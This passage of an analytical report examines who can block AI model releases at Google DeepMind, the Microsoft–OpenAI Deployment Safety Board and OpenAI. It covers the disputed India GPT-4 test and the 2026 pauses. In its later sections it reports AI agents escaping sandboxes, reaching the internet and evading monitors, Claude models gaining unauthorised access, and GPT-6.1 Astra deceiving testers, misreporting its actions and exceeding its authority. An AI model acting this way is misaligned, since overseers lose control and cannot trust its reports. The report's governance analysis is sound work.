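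Further development faces even fewer restrictions. Google says it must adequately secure the weights of a model at a critical level to keep developing it. But the framework does not require the governance function to approve the next training run.

When the unnamed function that approves releases judges the risk of misuse, it may also use the kind of marginal risk argument that Anthropic allows, comparing the model with what rivals already offer. Anthropic requires other bodies to approve a decision that relies heavily on this argument. Google's framework has no such rule, so the same function can make the comparison and approve the release.

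Google makes an exception for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. These releases still need approval, but staff may skip the full capability assessment if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

### From named councils to an unnamed function

Google used to be more specific about who did what. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) set an "alert threshold" to warn staff that a model might soon reach a critical level. Once a model crossed it, staff had to prepare a response plan. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and the Google Trust & Compliance Council, would review and approve the plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

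This is the strongest formal right that Google has publicly associated with the RSC. A response plan could put a model's release or further development on hold until adequate protections were available, so a body that approved such plans had a say in whether work stopped. But Google did not guarantee the RSC this right. It introduced the three councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or," so it could use any one of them or a different body. It also did not explain whether work would stop if a council rejected a plan.

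Even then, Google did not name the body that would approve the release itself. Later versions required approval in more situations but still did not name the approver.

| Version | What needs approval | What the approver judges | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | General public release of a model at a critical level for misuse, which then included AI research | The safety case | "Appropriate corporate governance body" |
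| 3.0, September 2025 | Any external release of a model at a critical level for misuse or AI research; for AI research, also large-scale internal use | The safety case | "Appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Any external release of a model at a critical or tracked level; for AI research and misalignment, also high-risk internal use | The remaining risk, including a safety case at a critical level | "Appropriate governance function" |

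Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the three councils and the requirement that someone approve the response plan. Google also dropped the passage about pausing work, though it still promises not to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The RSC may have kept the same role in practice, but the framework has not assigned it one since September 2025.

Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure," with clearly defined responsibilities at all levels of the organisation. The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating a problem, but does not name a council, an officer or the governance function. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed this version as the latest.

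In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member considered the update an improvement overall but called its governance section "thin." The reviewer objected that Google had not explained who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. Those omissions leave most of the six questions for comparing safety roles unanswered.

### What a reader can infer about an unnamed approver

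The one firm inference from the framework is that Google has committed itself to making a decision before certain releases. If it released a model at a critical level without anyone accepting the remaining risk, it would break its own rule, and an employee who discovered this could cite the exact sentence it broke.

The Launch Review forum may itself be the governance function, at least for releases, since Google says the forum approves them. But the forum might instead check that another body has already accepted the safety case. Google could also use different approvers for different cases, since "appropriate" could mean a junior group for a small trial and a senior one for a worldwide launch. "Function" could also mean a committee, a department or one executive.

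The published rule allows different results on Friday, depending on which of these the function is. If it is a safety committee whose members do not answer to the product team, the product team cannot release the model until it persuades the committee. If it is the executive in charge of Gemini, that executive can hear the safety staff's objections, find the remaining risk acceptable and release the model the same afternoon.

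For the same reason, nobody outside Google can tell who could overrule the approver, or whether the approver could lose the job for refusing a release. If a release goes badly, the public cannot tell who accepted the risk, regardless of what the law may require Google to disclose about responsibility.

Google may have sensible reasons for not naming the approver. Large companies reorganise often, so a policy that named a committee could soon be out of date. A list of committees also reveals little about who has the final say, as version 2.0 showed. Google could avoid both problems by describing the approver's position instead, for example by promising that nobody responsible for a model's launch date will decide whether its risks are acceptable.

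### Who stands above the approver

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its chief executive until August 2026 and the obvious person to settle a dispute within the division. That month Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, in charge as senior vice-president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would advise Kavukcuoglu and work on strategy with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

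Kavukcuoglu is also Google's chief AI architect, and Hassabis described the Gemini models as being in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues. If Kavukcuoglu can overrule the Launch Review forum, the executive responsible for building Gemini also makes the division's final decision on whether it is safe to release. Google has not published a rule that gives or denies him this power, but in most companies the head of a division can overrule an internal committee unless a rule prevents it.

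Google did not give the division a new chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) anonymously that they saw this as part of a gradual loss of independence and a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson said that Hassabis was taking on an expanded role focused on science and long-term strategy. Three engineers are a small sample, and their complaint was about the division's general position, not a safety decision. But the change brings the division's leadership closer to Google's, because Kavukcuoglu works at headquarters and also holds a company-wide post.

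DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that Google was also moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which includes lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access.

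Google once argued for keeping such staff near the engineers. In April 2024 it moved responsible AI teams from its research organisation into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled," as it explained in *Building for our AI future*. Reviewers outside the division may feel less pressure from its launch dates, but a team that shares managers with the company's lobbyists may feel pressure to avoid findings that would embarrass Google in front of regulators. The move out of DeepMind may also affect the RSC, since King, one of its chairs, was the division's vice-president for responsibility.

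Pichai and the rest of Google's management oversee the division, and Alphabet's board oversees them. The board could presumably order management to hold back a model, as almost any company's board could. Unlike Anthropic, Google has no published rule requiring the board's approval for any category of release. Google says that "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which might include the board, review changes to the framework, but it does not name those bodies either.

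### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind began in 2010 as an independent company, and Google later bought it. Its leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure but failed to get one, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Verge's May 2021 article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. If they had succeeded, a DeepMind council might have had a legal or contractual right to refuse Google a model.

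Google instead integrated the lab more closely. In April 2023 Pichai combined DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research to form Google DeepMind, as Hassabis told employees in a message the division published. The RSC and Launch Review forum therefore belong to a part of Google that Google's chief executive can reorganise, and the 2026 changes suggest that management is willing to do so.

The failed bid is good evidence that final control lies with Google and its parent, even though the public account is second-hand. It is weaker evidence about how Google uses that control. A parent company might keep a valuable subsidiary for purely commercial reasons and still leave safety decisions to the subsidiary's staff. But those staff would be deciding with Google's permission, which Google could withdraw.

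## Could the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board bind either company?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) probably could not stop either company from deploying a model it was determined to release. Some people at OpenAI treated the board's approval as a requirement, but in 2022 Microsoft reportedly gave Bing users in India an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, without that approval. The two companies also had separate products and separate ways of reaching the public.

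### What Microsoft disclosed in 2023

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a 26 October 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies established the board's processes in 2021, before any regulation or outside commitment required such a review. Together they defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment." On paper, the arrangement applied to both companies, since "first release" would cover OpenAI's own launches and "downstream deployment" would cover a Microsoft product, such as Bing, built on an OpenAI model.

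Staff prepared detailed documents for each review, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The documents recorded how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Where appropriate, they also covered evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The review also looked for capabilities nobody had noticed yet. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

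Microsoft could hold back a product that the DSB had accepted, because it carried out its own review after the joint one. It tested the model inside the product, where it could add further protections and measure their effect. Difficult questions could go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which the company's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chaired. OpenAI also has its own review chain, which ends with its chief executive and the board committee above him.

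Microsoft's description of the DSB does not name the board's members or say how many each company appointed. It also omits the thresholds, any voting rule and any procedure for resolving a deadlock. It refers throughout to a "review," which could mean either an advisory role or a right of approval.

If OpenAI had built the model in the Friday example and Microsoft wanted to put it in a search engine, the outcome would depend on the missing rules. If a release needed both companies' consent, OpenAI's members could stop it by refusing. If the members voted and each company had the same number of seats, they might tie, and the release would go ahead only if that was the default. If Microsoft had a casting vote, OpenAI's members could only advise on Microsoft's products.

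### What Microsoft ran in India

In late 2020, well before GPT-4 existed, Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India "based on earlier models," according to a company statement quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. Sydney was the chatbot's code name. The dispute is over which model Microsoft was using by late 2022, and whether the DSB had approved it.

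On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the Sydney chatbot had turned rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled those users got from the new Bing three months later. The Microsoft representative who answered Gupta did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

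These posts are weak evidence about which model Microsoft was running, because older models can be rude too, but they are better evidence that Microsoft was not following its own test closely. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, said in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no negative feedback of this type, though he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If complaints from a live test did not reach the executive in charge, the DSB could hardly have relied on Microsoft to pass them on.

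Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the more serious allegation in June 2024, in a *New York Times* report that NZ Herald republished. He said some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing being tested in India contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this.

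*The New Yorker* covered the test again on 7 April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation supported Kokotajlo on the main points.

| Question | Kokotajlo, 2024 | Microsoft's response, 2024 | *The New Yorker*, 2026, as Madhyamam reports it |
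|---|---|---|---|
| Did the test use GPT-4? | Some OpenAI employees believed so | No, and it used no other OpenAI model | Yes, without users' knowledge |
| Had the DSB approved it? | No, from what he was told | Shaw disputed the claim and said a predecessor to the board had approved the release in early 2023 | No, Microsoft went ahead without clearance |
| What did OpenAI's side do? | The DSB learned of the test and did nothing to stop a wider release | Not addressed | OpenAI had advised against the test |

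Shaw's denial contradicts *The New Yorker*'s findings. The magazine's investigation drew on internal documents as well as interviews, so Microsoft probably did give some users in India answers from an early GPT-4 without waiting for the joint review. But Kokotajlo and the magazine may have relied on some of the same people, so their agreement does not prove this.

Even if the test did use GPT-4, Microsoft could have argued that a limited test was not a release. But the trigger it described in 2023 was a model's capability, not its number of users, and putting GPT-4 into Bing looks like downstream deployment even on a small scale. Microsoft's argument would be stronger if the rules in force in 2022 were looser than those it later described.

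Shaw responded that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Yet Microsoft had written in October 2023 that the joint Deployment Safety Board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for GPT-4. Both statements could be true if the companies began with an informal process and only later gave it a name and a fixed membership. In that case, the body that Microsoft reportedly bypassed in India may have had less formal authority than that name suggests.

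### Who at OpenAI knew

The accounts appear to conflict over what OpenAI knew beforehand. Kokotajlo said the DSB found out about the India test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, which would mean somebody at the company knew about it in advance. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's managers or engineers heard of Microsoft's plans and didn't tell the DSB. Alternatively, someone may have confused OpenAI's reported warning about the later Bing launch with advice against the India test.

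OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the DSB, had learned of the India test by November 2023. That month the directors briefly fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the test was one of the "red flags" that led them to do it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. It is unclear whether they found out early enough to press Altman to object to the launch of the new Bing in February 2023.

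When Kokotajlo and others criticised OpenAI in June 2024, its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the *New York Times* that the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems and that employees had ways to express concerns. Her published remarks did not address India.

### The warning about Bing

Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023, a month before OpenAI made GPT-4 public. Microsoft (2023) said it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release. Some of the first users had disturbing conversations with the chatbot. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine.

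In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* says OpenAI warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, according to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*, but they described a specific concern, and the chatbot soon behaved as OpenAI had reportedly feared.

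Microsoft said that specialists had tried many times to break the system before the limited release, and that it had added filters and links to sources. It later restricted the length of conversations, because very long ones could confuse the model. Scott told Roose that problems like those Roose had found "would be impossible to discover in the lab." That is a reasonable argument for releasing a product gradually, but it is less convincing if Microsoft had already run a similar chatbot in India and missed complaints about the same behaviour.

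If Shaw was right that a joint body approved the early 2023 release, OpenAI's representatives either agreed to it despite the warning or could not prevent it. OpenAI's engineers may have given the warning early, and the reviewers may have later decided that Microsoft had done enough. Or OpenAI may have had serious doubts but not wanted to refuse a partner that had invested billions of dollars in it. Either way, OpenAI's reported objection was advice that Microsoft was free to reject.

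### Disputed approvals inside OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct towards the review process is also disputed. According to a thread by Farrow, summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and, Farrow wrote, found that the most controversial features "had not, in fact" been approved.

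The date suggests that the model was GPT-4 and the panel was the DSB or its predecessor, though the summary names neither. If the account is accurate, some features had gone through the panel and others had not, so a statement that "the features" had approval could have been partly true but misleading. The directors discovered the gap only because Toner asked for the paperwork. An approval right is of little use to directors if they must rely on the chief executive to tell them whether anyone has exercised it.

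The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the DSB's review. That summary does not name the model.

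Other evidence from the trial suggests which one she meant. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, including in what he said about OpenAI's legal department, according to a trial report on SarkariForms. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told an expert on nonprofit governance that he expected to prove Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. The expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming Molo's account was true and had not investigated it.

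OpenAI could have skipped a review of GPT-4 Turbo in good faith. The companies used capability thresholds to decide which models the DSB should see, and someone at OpenAI could sincerely have believed that an updated version of GPT-4, which the DSB had already reviewed, did not cross a new one. But Murati's complaint was about Altman's honesty, so it would stand even if the model was exempt. Her account also has some weight because she was not simply his opponent; she supported his return in 2023, believing that OpenAI was otherwise at risk of falling apart.

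The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not resolve these questions, because OpenAI could win whether or not Altman had misdescribed a safety review. Musk had sued on the grounds that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company and abandoned its charitable goals, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

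### An approval right that depends on a partner

The DSB could block a release only if it heard about it in time and could keep the model from the company that wanted to use it. If *The New Yorker*'s account is right, neither condition was met in India. Microsoft already had GPT-4 and could connect it to Bing without further help from OpenAI. A few Microsoft teams, though not most, had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to an agency account in Lokmat Times of the *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI also developed its models on Microsoft's computers.

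After a breach by Microsoft, OpenAI could still have complained publicly, relied on whatever their contract provided, or tried to withhold its next model. Each would have damaged the relationship OpenAI depended on for money and computing power. Microsoft had similar reasons not to press OpenAI over a skipped review. It licensed OpenAI's models for Bing, Office and its cloud service, so delaying a model could hold up Microsoft's products. A joint board works best as a check when one partner loses little by saying no, but here a refusal could have hurt both companies.

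Such a board brings in a second group of experts who did not build the model and may notice different problems. It can work well as long as both companies want it to, and Microsoft says the board reviewed several models. The approval rule also gave people grounds to object when somebody ignored it. OpenAI employees could describe the India test as a release without approval, a more definite complaint than that Microsoft had been careless. The test then helped to turn OpenAI's directors against Altman. But Microsoft, which had run the test, did not bear that consequence; it fell on Altman, who was back in his job as OpenAI's chief executive within days.

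Microsoft supported a stronger check in the paper that described the DSB, where it called for governments to license the development and deployment of highly capable models. A regulator that could withdraw a licence could penalise Microsoft without the company's cooperation and would not depend on it for income.

### Does the board still exist?

It is unclear whether the DSB survived the October 2025 revision of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2023 Microsoft said it expected the process "to evolve over time," so its description from that year does not establish what the companies do now. Neither do the investigation and testimony of 2026, which concern events in 2022 and 2023. The DSB may still meet, or the companies may have replaced it or let it lapse. Without a later statement from either company, there is not enough evidence to count it as a current check on a release.

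If the DSB has lapsed, the newer arrangements may leave a gap. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets its Safety and Security Committee halt releases, but the agreement does not bind Microsoft. If Microsoft already had a copy of a model, the committee's order would not by itself stop Microsoft from putting it into a product. OpenAI would need a right under its contract with Microsoft to make the order effective.

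## Have these bodies ever stopped or delayed a model?

AI companies have stopped or delayed work on their models several times since 2025, but none of the public cases clearly shows a safety body doing so against management's wishes. The closest case is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested a delay and that nobody pushed back. In the better-documented cases, the company announced that "we" had paused something, and an executive gave the reasons.

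Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety body blocked a release or management chose to delay it on safety advice. If a release slips by two weeks, the reviewer may have refused consent, or the chief executive may have read the test results and agreed to wait. Outsiders would need to know who made the decision and whether anyone in charge wanted to go ahead.

| Date | What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | Who is on record |
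|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI: release of a model with published weights | Until August 2025, after an earlier delay of a month | More safety tests | Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Securing its research systems after the Hugging Face attack | "We" |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard, and its largest planned training run | The large run restarted on 28 August; other work varied | Astra's possible Critical hacking ability | "We"; Altman spoke for the company |
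| July–August 2026 | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Improving security and alignment | The company |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | The company |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Deception and exceeding its authority in tests | The company; its head of safety systems gave the reasons |

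### OpenAI's holds in August 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI imposed several overlapping pauses. It immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided task by task what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them against attack.

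The hold on Astra had a different cause. On 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first.

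OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. On 1 September it wrote that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The pauses never covered all of the company's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in mid-August that smaller-scale training and tests were continuing, along with other research and work on customer products.

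OpenAI's delay of Astra is harder to measure because the company had not announced a release date. Altman wrote on 7 August that OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses some work on new Astra model on cyber concerns*. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It planned to release the model with its most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

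OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. The government does not appear to have ordered the delay, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

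### Who made the August decisions?

OpenAI's three posts about the August holds describe the decisions as the company's own and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the SSC. Managers explained the decisions in public. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if models' capabilities outpaced its work on safety, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Axios reported that Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. Later that month Altman told *TIME* magazine that "we clearly had some missteps as a company," according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

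The most specific account of who stopped what also comes second-hand from *TIME*. According to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026), researchers noticed safety anomalies while training a model that OpenAI intended to be its biggest leap in performance. "OpenAI leadership" then paused the run and halted several experimental projects. If this is right, management stopped its own work on the advice of its staff. But the site mainly covers consumer technology, and its article may not use "leadership" in the strict sense of OpenAI's framework.

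There is good reason to think the SAG took part anyway. Under OpenAI's published rules, the SAG decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the classification of Astra on 1 September was such a decision. If the company followed its rules, the SAG was part of the "we." A chief executive also could not simply have ignored the SAG's finding, because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

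An advisory body can have considerable power without ordering a halt itself if its classification of a model means the company's own rules require one. The chief executive could still reject the classification or decide that the existing safeguards were sufficient, but he would have to do so explicitly. There is no sign that Altman wanted to do either. The two-week pause in training is weaker evidence of the SAG's influence because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face attack, not to a model's classification.

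### The September pause and its end

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it had contained the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the resumption on 23 October.

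OpenAI used the pause to attack its own systems. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

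*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause, it said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." This condition lets OpenAI decide when it is confident enough to resume. Its public explanations, as reported in the press, do not credit the SAG or the SSC with stopping the work or agreeing to restart it. If the SSC had decided to stop the work, that would have helped settle whether its power extends beyond releases.

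Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told both organisations it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Training had resumed three weeks before they published.

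### The release OpenAI withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking back.

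Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said a model that gives up at obstacles is not much use, but one that pushes on may do things nobody has allowed. GPT-6.1 was more persistent than earlier models, and OpenAI did not think it had the balance right.

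Jain's statement does not mention the SAG or the SSC, and it does not establish that Jain made the decision. Jain could have made it as the chief executive's designee, but the head of safety systems would be the natural person to explain the decision whoever made it. Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The best reading is that staff raised a problem and management accepted their view.

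Altman told CNBC that the model was slightly worse on some safety tests and that the decision was closer to an excess of caution than a response to a large, frightening risk, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*. He might say this whether he had made the cautious choice himself or had accepted a recommendation he found rather strict. Neither would amount to a block unless he had wanted to release the model and could not.

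Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral," meaning that no regulator was involved. He gives the company credit for it, since the announcement came a day before its annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He cites signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models as a reason to doubt that it was a publicity stunt. But he objects to a private company making the decision at all, because its rivals may use the delay to get ahead and it may choose differently next time.

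OpenAI gave something up by withholding the release, which makes the case better evidence that the company is willing to stop than if it had lost nothing. The case is still poor evidence of whether anyone could make the company stop. Withholding the release may also not end work on the model, since OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base while it works on the failings.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had held models back before, and at least one example is public. In July 2025, OpenAI had already postponed a model with published weights by a month and was due to release it the following week when Altman announced an indefinite delay for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. Aidan Clark, who led the team, gave a broader reason: OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect. The company released the model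 that August. Here too, the chief executive announced the decision, and safety may not have been the only motive.

### Anthropic's precautions

Anthropic's best-known precaution added protections to a release but did not stop it. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections under its policy at the time. They were meant to make the model's weights harder to steal and to limit its use in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra the following year.

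The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) formally shared responsibility for this decision with the chief executive. But there is no public sign that the two disagreed or that the new protections delayed the launch, so this case does not show whether a refusal would have held.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had since halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

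Earlier that month, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is compatible with the halts it went on to report, because a company can suspend some tests and training environments while the rest of its work continues. But the earlier statement gave little sign that Anthropic was about to report any halts.

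It is unclear what part the RSO played. The RSO must approve "relevant" development decisions, which might well include suspending a risky training environment, but an engineering manager could also suspend one as a matter of routine. The RSO's part in Anthropic's two later pauses, both of which Amodei announced, is just as unclear.

### Google DeepMind's missing case

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced that it withheld a model or paused training because a safety body objected. That is weak evidence that it has never happened. Google publishes its safety findings about a model when it releases the model, so the public might never learn of one that its Launch Review forum rejected. Engineers might also withdraw a model before the forum meets. If Google did announce a delay, it might not say whether safety, quality or cost was the main reason.

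### What Kolter has said about the committee

Shortly after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that his four-member committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent). He declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

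Kolter's testimony about two formal requests goes further than the interview did. It is the best public evidence that any of the five bodies has, as a body, tried to delay a model. But it is his own account of a committee he leads, and management granted the requests without resistance, which makes them closer to accepted advice than to blocks. Linking them to any of the pauses in 2026 would be a guess.

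Kolter's wording in the interview is weaker than the agreement with California, which lets the committee halt a release. He may have been describing how the committee prefers to work, since it has little need to mention that power if management knows about it and treats requests as orders. But the same wording would fit a committee that had never been sure management would obey its orders, and only a refusal by management would show which explanation is right.

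Without at least a count of delays, the public cannot tell whether the committee is active or idle. Keeping the proceedings confidential lets members speak more frankly and lets executives change their minds without public embarrassment. Publishing the reason for a delay might also reveal a weakness that somebody could exploit. These arguments for confidentiality are much weaker when only the number of delays is published.

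### The rush to test GPT-4o

The best-known complaint about rushed testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The *Washington Post* reported that July that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests, which took about a week, to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

A week of tests can be enough if the staff have prepared well and the results are reassuring. The complaint matters because if a company sets the launch date first and fits the tests into the time left, a reviewer who finds a problem on the last day has to ask executives to cancel a launch they have already planned. Many people would hesitate to do that over an uncertain result.

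The SAG had existed for several months by then, but the public accounts do not describe Altman rejecting a formal SAG objection. The episode is therefore evidence of pressure on the people who supplied the SAG's evidence, not of a failed attempt to block the model. Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India is a more direct example of weak power, because the company apparently went ahead without approval from the body that was supposed to grant it.

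### Why missing vetoes are hard to interpret

Two companies could both truthfully report that no safety body had blocked a release, even if their safety reviewers had very different influence. At one, engineers might know that the reviewer will reject a model that helps ordinary users with cyberattacks, so they test for this early and postpone three launches before the formal review begins. At the other, the reviewer might object to three models and the chief executive might release them all.

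A reviewer who has lost several arguments may also stop objecting and ask only for small changes that management will accept. Or a company may choose reviewers who rarely disagree with it. In either case, even an investigator with access to the files would find no veto or overruled objection.

The SAG is especially unlikely to refuse a release outright, because its instructions steer it towards conditions that would make the release safer. Astra's restricted launch fits that pattern. If the SAG proposed the restrictions, it may have greatly influenced the outcome without opposing the release.

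A long list of vetoes also wouldn't prove that a company was careful. The reviewers might have been strong, or the engineers might have left safety until the last week and relied on the reviewers to catch their mistakes. Naval Reactors has no well-documented case of stopping a ship from sailing either, perhaps because its Director can demand changes to a reactor years before the ship is built.

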